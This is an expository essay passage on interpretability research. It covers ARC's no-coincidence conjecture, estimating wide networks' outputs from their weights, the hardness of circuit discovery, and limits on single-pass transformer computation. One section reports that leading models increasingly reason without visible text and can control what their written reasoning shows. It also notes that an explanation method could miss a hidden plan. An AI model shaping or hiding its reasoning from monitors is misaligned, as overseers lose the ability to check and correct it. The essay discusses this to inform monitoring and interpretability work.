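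The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a proponent of the conjecture reports experiments with small circuits that had no matches. The reason was obvious from looking at each circuit, but small circuits have little room for subtle reasons. Researchers also proved a similar statement about counting triangles in a graph, but the problem was too simple to be informative. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose using random neural networks instead of circuits. They prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if the function each neuron applies averages to zero, so a strong pattern in those outputs would be a clear coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

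One critic in the discussion defends Wolfram's view that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program and checking. For instance, there need not be any reason why an arbitrary automaton stops after exactly 100 steps. The reply is that such facts aren't surprising enough for the conjecture to apply, since it covers only coincidences so unlikely that luck shouldn't produce them in any circuit. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 programs, so if each has a 1 percent chance of some behaviour, about ten will show it by luck.

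The reply addresses the example but not the critic's broader point. Some true statements have only enormously long proofs, and the same could hold for informal reasons. One defender of the conjecture acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee a short explanation. If the length of the advice grew as the square of the circuit's size, a circuit of a million gates would need a trillion symbols. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects the length to be roughly proportional to the circuit's size. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows that the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Neither ARC nor Wolfram expects an explanation that a person could read, but they differ on whether a computer could use an unreadable one to predict what the network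 does without running it.

### Estimating a network's output from its weights

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. This is slow, because halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, introduced in 2025, a method that analyzes the network's weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, if given suitable advice about the network's structure. The method is not allowed to rely on the assumption that untried inputs behave like those already tried.

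Knowing that a network has separate parts can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. Without that knowledge, we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the alarm go off once.

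In simple cases, we can calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it. For example, a common type of neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks with random weights. A neuron in the next layer adds up many nearly independent outputs, so its input roughly follows a bell curve. The method carries a summary of these inputs from layer to layer: their averages, then the correlations between pairs of neurons, then corrections for larger groups, which describe how far the inputs depart from a bell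 curve.

If each layer has n neurons and the summary covers groups of up to K, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, but they tested the method on the common type described above, with 256 neurons per layer.

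- With two hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000.
- With four, it beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.
- With eight, the version that tracked groups of four neurons did worse than sampling.

The new method did especially well on rare events. Sampling with 5,695 runs can't usefully estimate the probability of an event that happens once in half a million inputs. With a similar amount of computation, the new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30 percent.

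These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often has a longer running time than sampling because no one has optimized the code. The center has since announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates (the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

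So a network can have a shortcut, at least if the task is to predict its average output rather than its output on a particular input. But these networks were untrained, and their random weights keep the neurons nearly independent, so the details average out as they do for the molecules of a gas. In a trained network, a particular combination of many neurons may matter a lot, and the method would leave it out. ARC hopes to supply advice that identifies such combinations and to update it at every training step.

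Results for trained networks are still preliminary. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the internals of small transformers beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress but no complete solution for networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second was trained. In 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the center's staff didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

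An explanation may also exist but be impossible to find from the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing they couldn't learn by running it. A network's workings could in principle be hidden in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it, instead of searching for it afterwards.

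In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But he gives less than a 50 percent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a method with limited room will explain whatever accounts for the model's good performance, so it could easily leave out a hidden plan that doesn't affect performance.

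### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers who want explanations that people can read usually look for a small circuit. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, so no one can try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that, for many versions of the problem, no fast search can always succeed unless P = NP or a similarly unlikely statement is true. Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when it only has to reproduce the network's output for one input. Several versions remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

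These results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks constructed to encode difficult logical puzzles, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse, just as natural proteins are easier to predict than arbitrary chains of amino acids. Hardness means that no efficient tool is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, even when that circuit is small. An analyst who finds only a large circuit therefore can't conclude that the behaviour has no simpler explanation.

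It is easy to find a working circuit with at least one essential neuron, though it may be far from the smallest such circuit. We put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the behaviour persists, we switch off more, and if it doesn't, we switch some back on. With 1,000 neurons, we need about ten tests to find a point where switching off one more neuron breaks the behaviour. The neurons still on at that point form the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

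### Long calculations in a fixed number of layers

The structure of a transformer limits what an explanation of its weights has to cover. Each layer depends on the output of the previous one, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can compute before it produces a token. If each layer of a 100-layer model could advance Rule 110 by one step, the model could compute 100 steps in a single pass. A million steps would take at least 10,000 passes, and the model would have to write out intermediate results between them.

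More precisely, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, mentioned earlier, limits a single pass to problems in TC⁰, a class inside NC. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve every problem in P if it may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens.

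A model that reliably carries out a long serial calculation therefore has to write part of it in the text it generates. People can then read part of the explanation, provided the text records the steps the model relies on. The theorem describes how the limit behaves as problems grow, but it doesn't give the number of steps a particular large model can fit into one pass. Models can also learn parallel shortcuts, such as combining rearrangements in pairs, which fit many steps into a few layers.

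In practice, models have come to do more in a single pass. In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on maths problems they had to answer immediately. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person three and a half minutes, and that this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns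 to predict text. These findings don't contradict the theorem, but they mean that calculations an analyst could once read now happen in layers that are much harder to interpret.

### Correct results without a readable account

A mathematical result can be certain but hard to understand. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and no short readable version existed when it came out. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. A program can check every step, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. Similarly, tests can show that a network predicts well long before anyone can explain why.

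The length of a first proof doesn't show that every proof must be long. In 1996, a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years. Its proof was very hard to follow, but by 1998 Bernd Dahn had rewritten it in a form that mathematicians could read. In 2014, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to prove one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of +1s and −1s, and their proof filled 13 gigabytes. A year later, Terence Tao proved the general statement in a paper of ordinary length.

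There won't always be a readable version. Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently powerful proof system has theorems that are short to state but whose shortest proofs are extremely long. Adding new assumptions can greatly shorten some of those proofs, but the larger system still has theorems like this.
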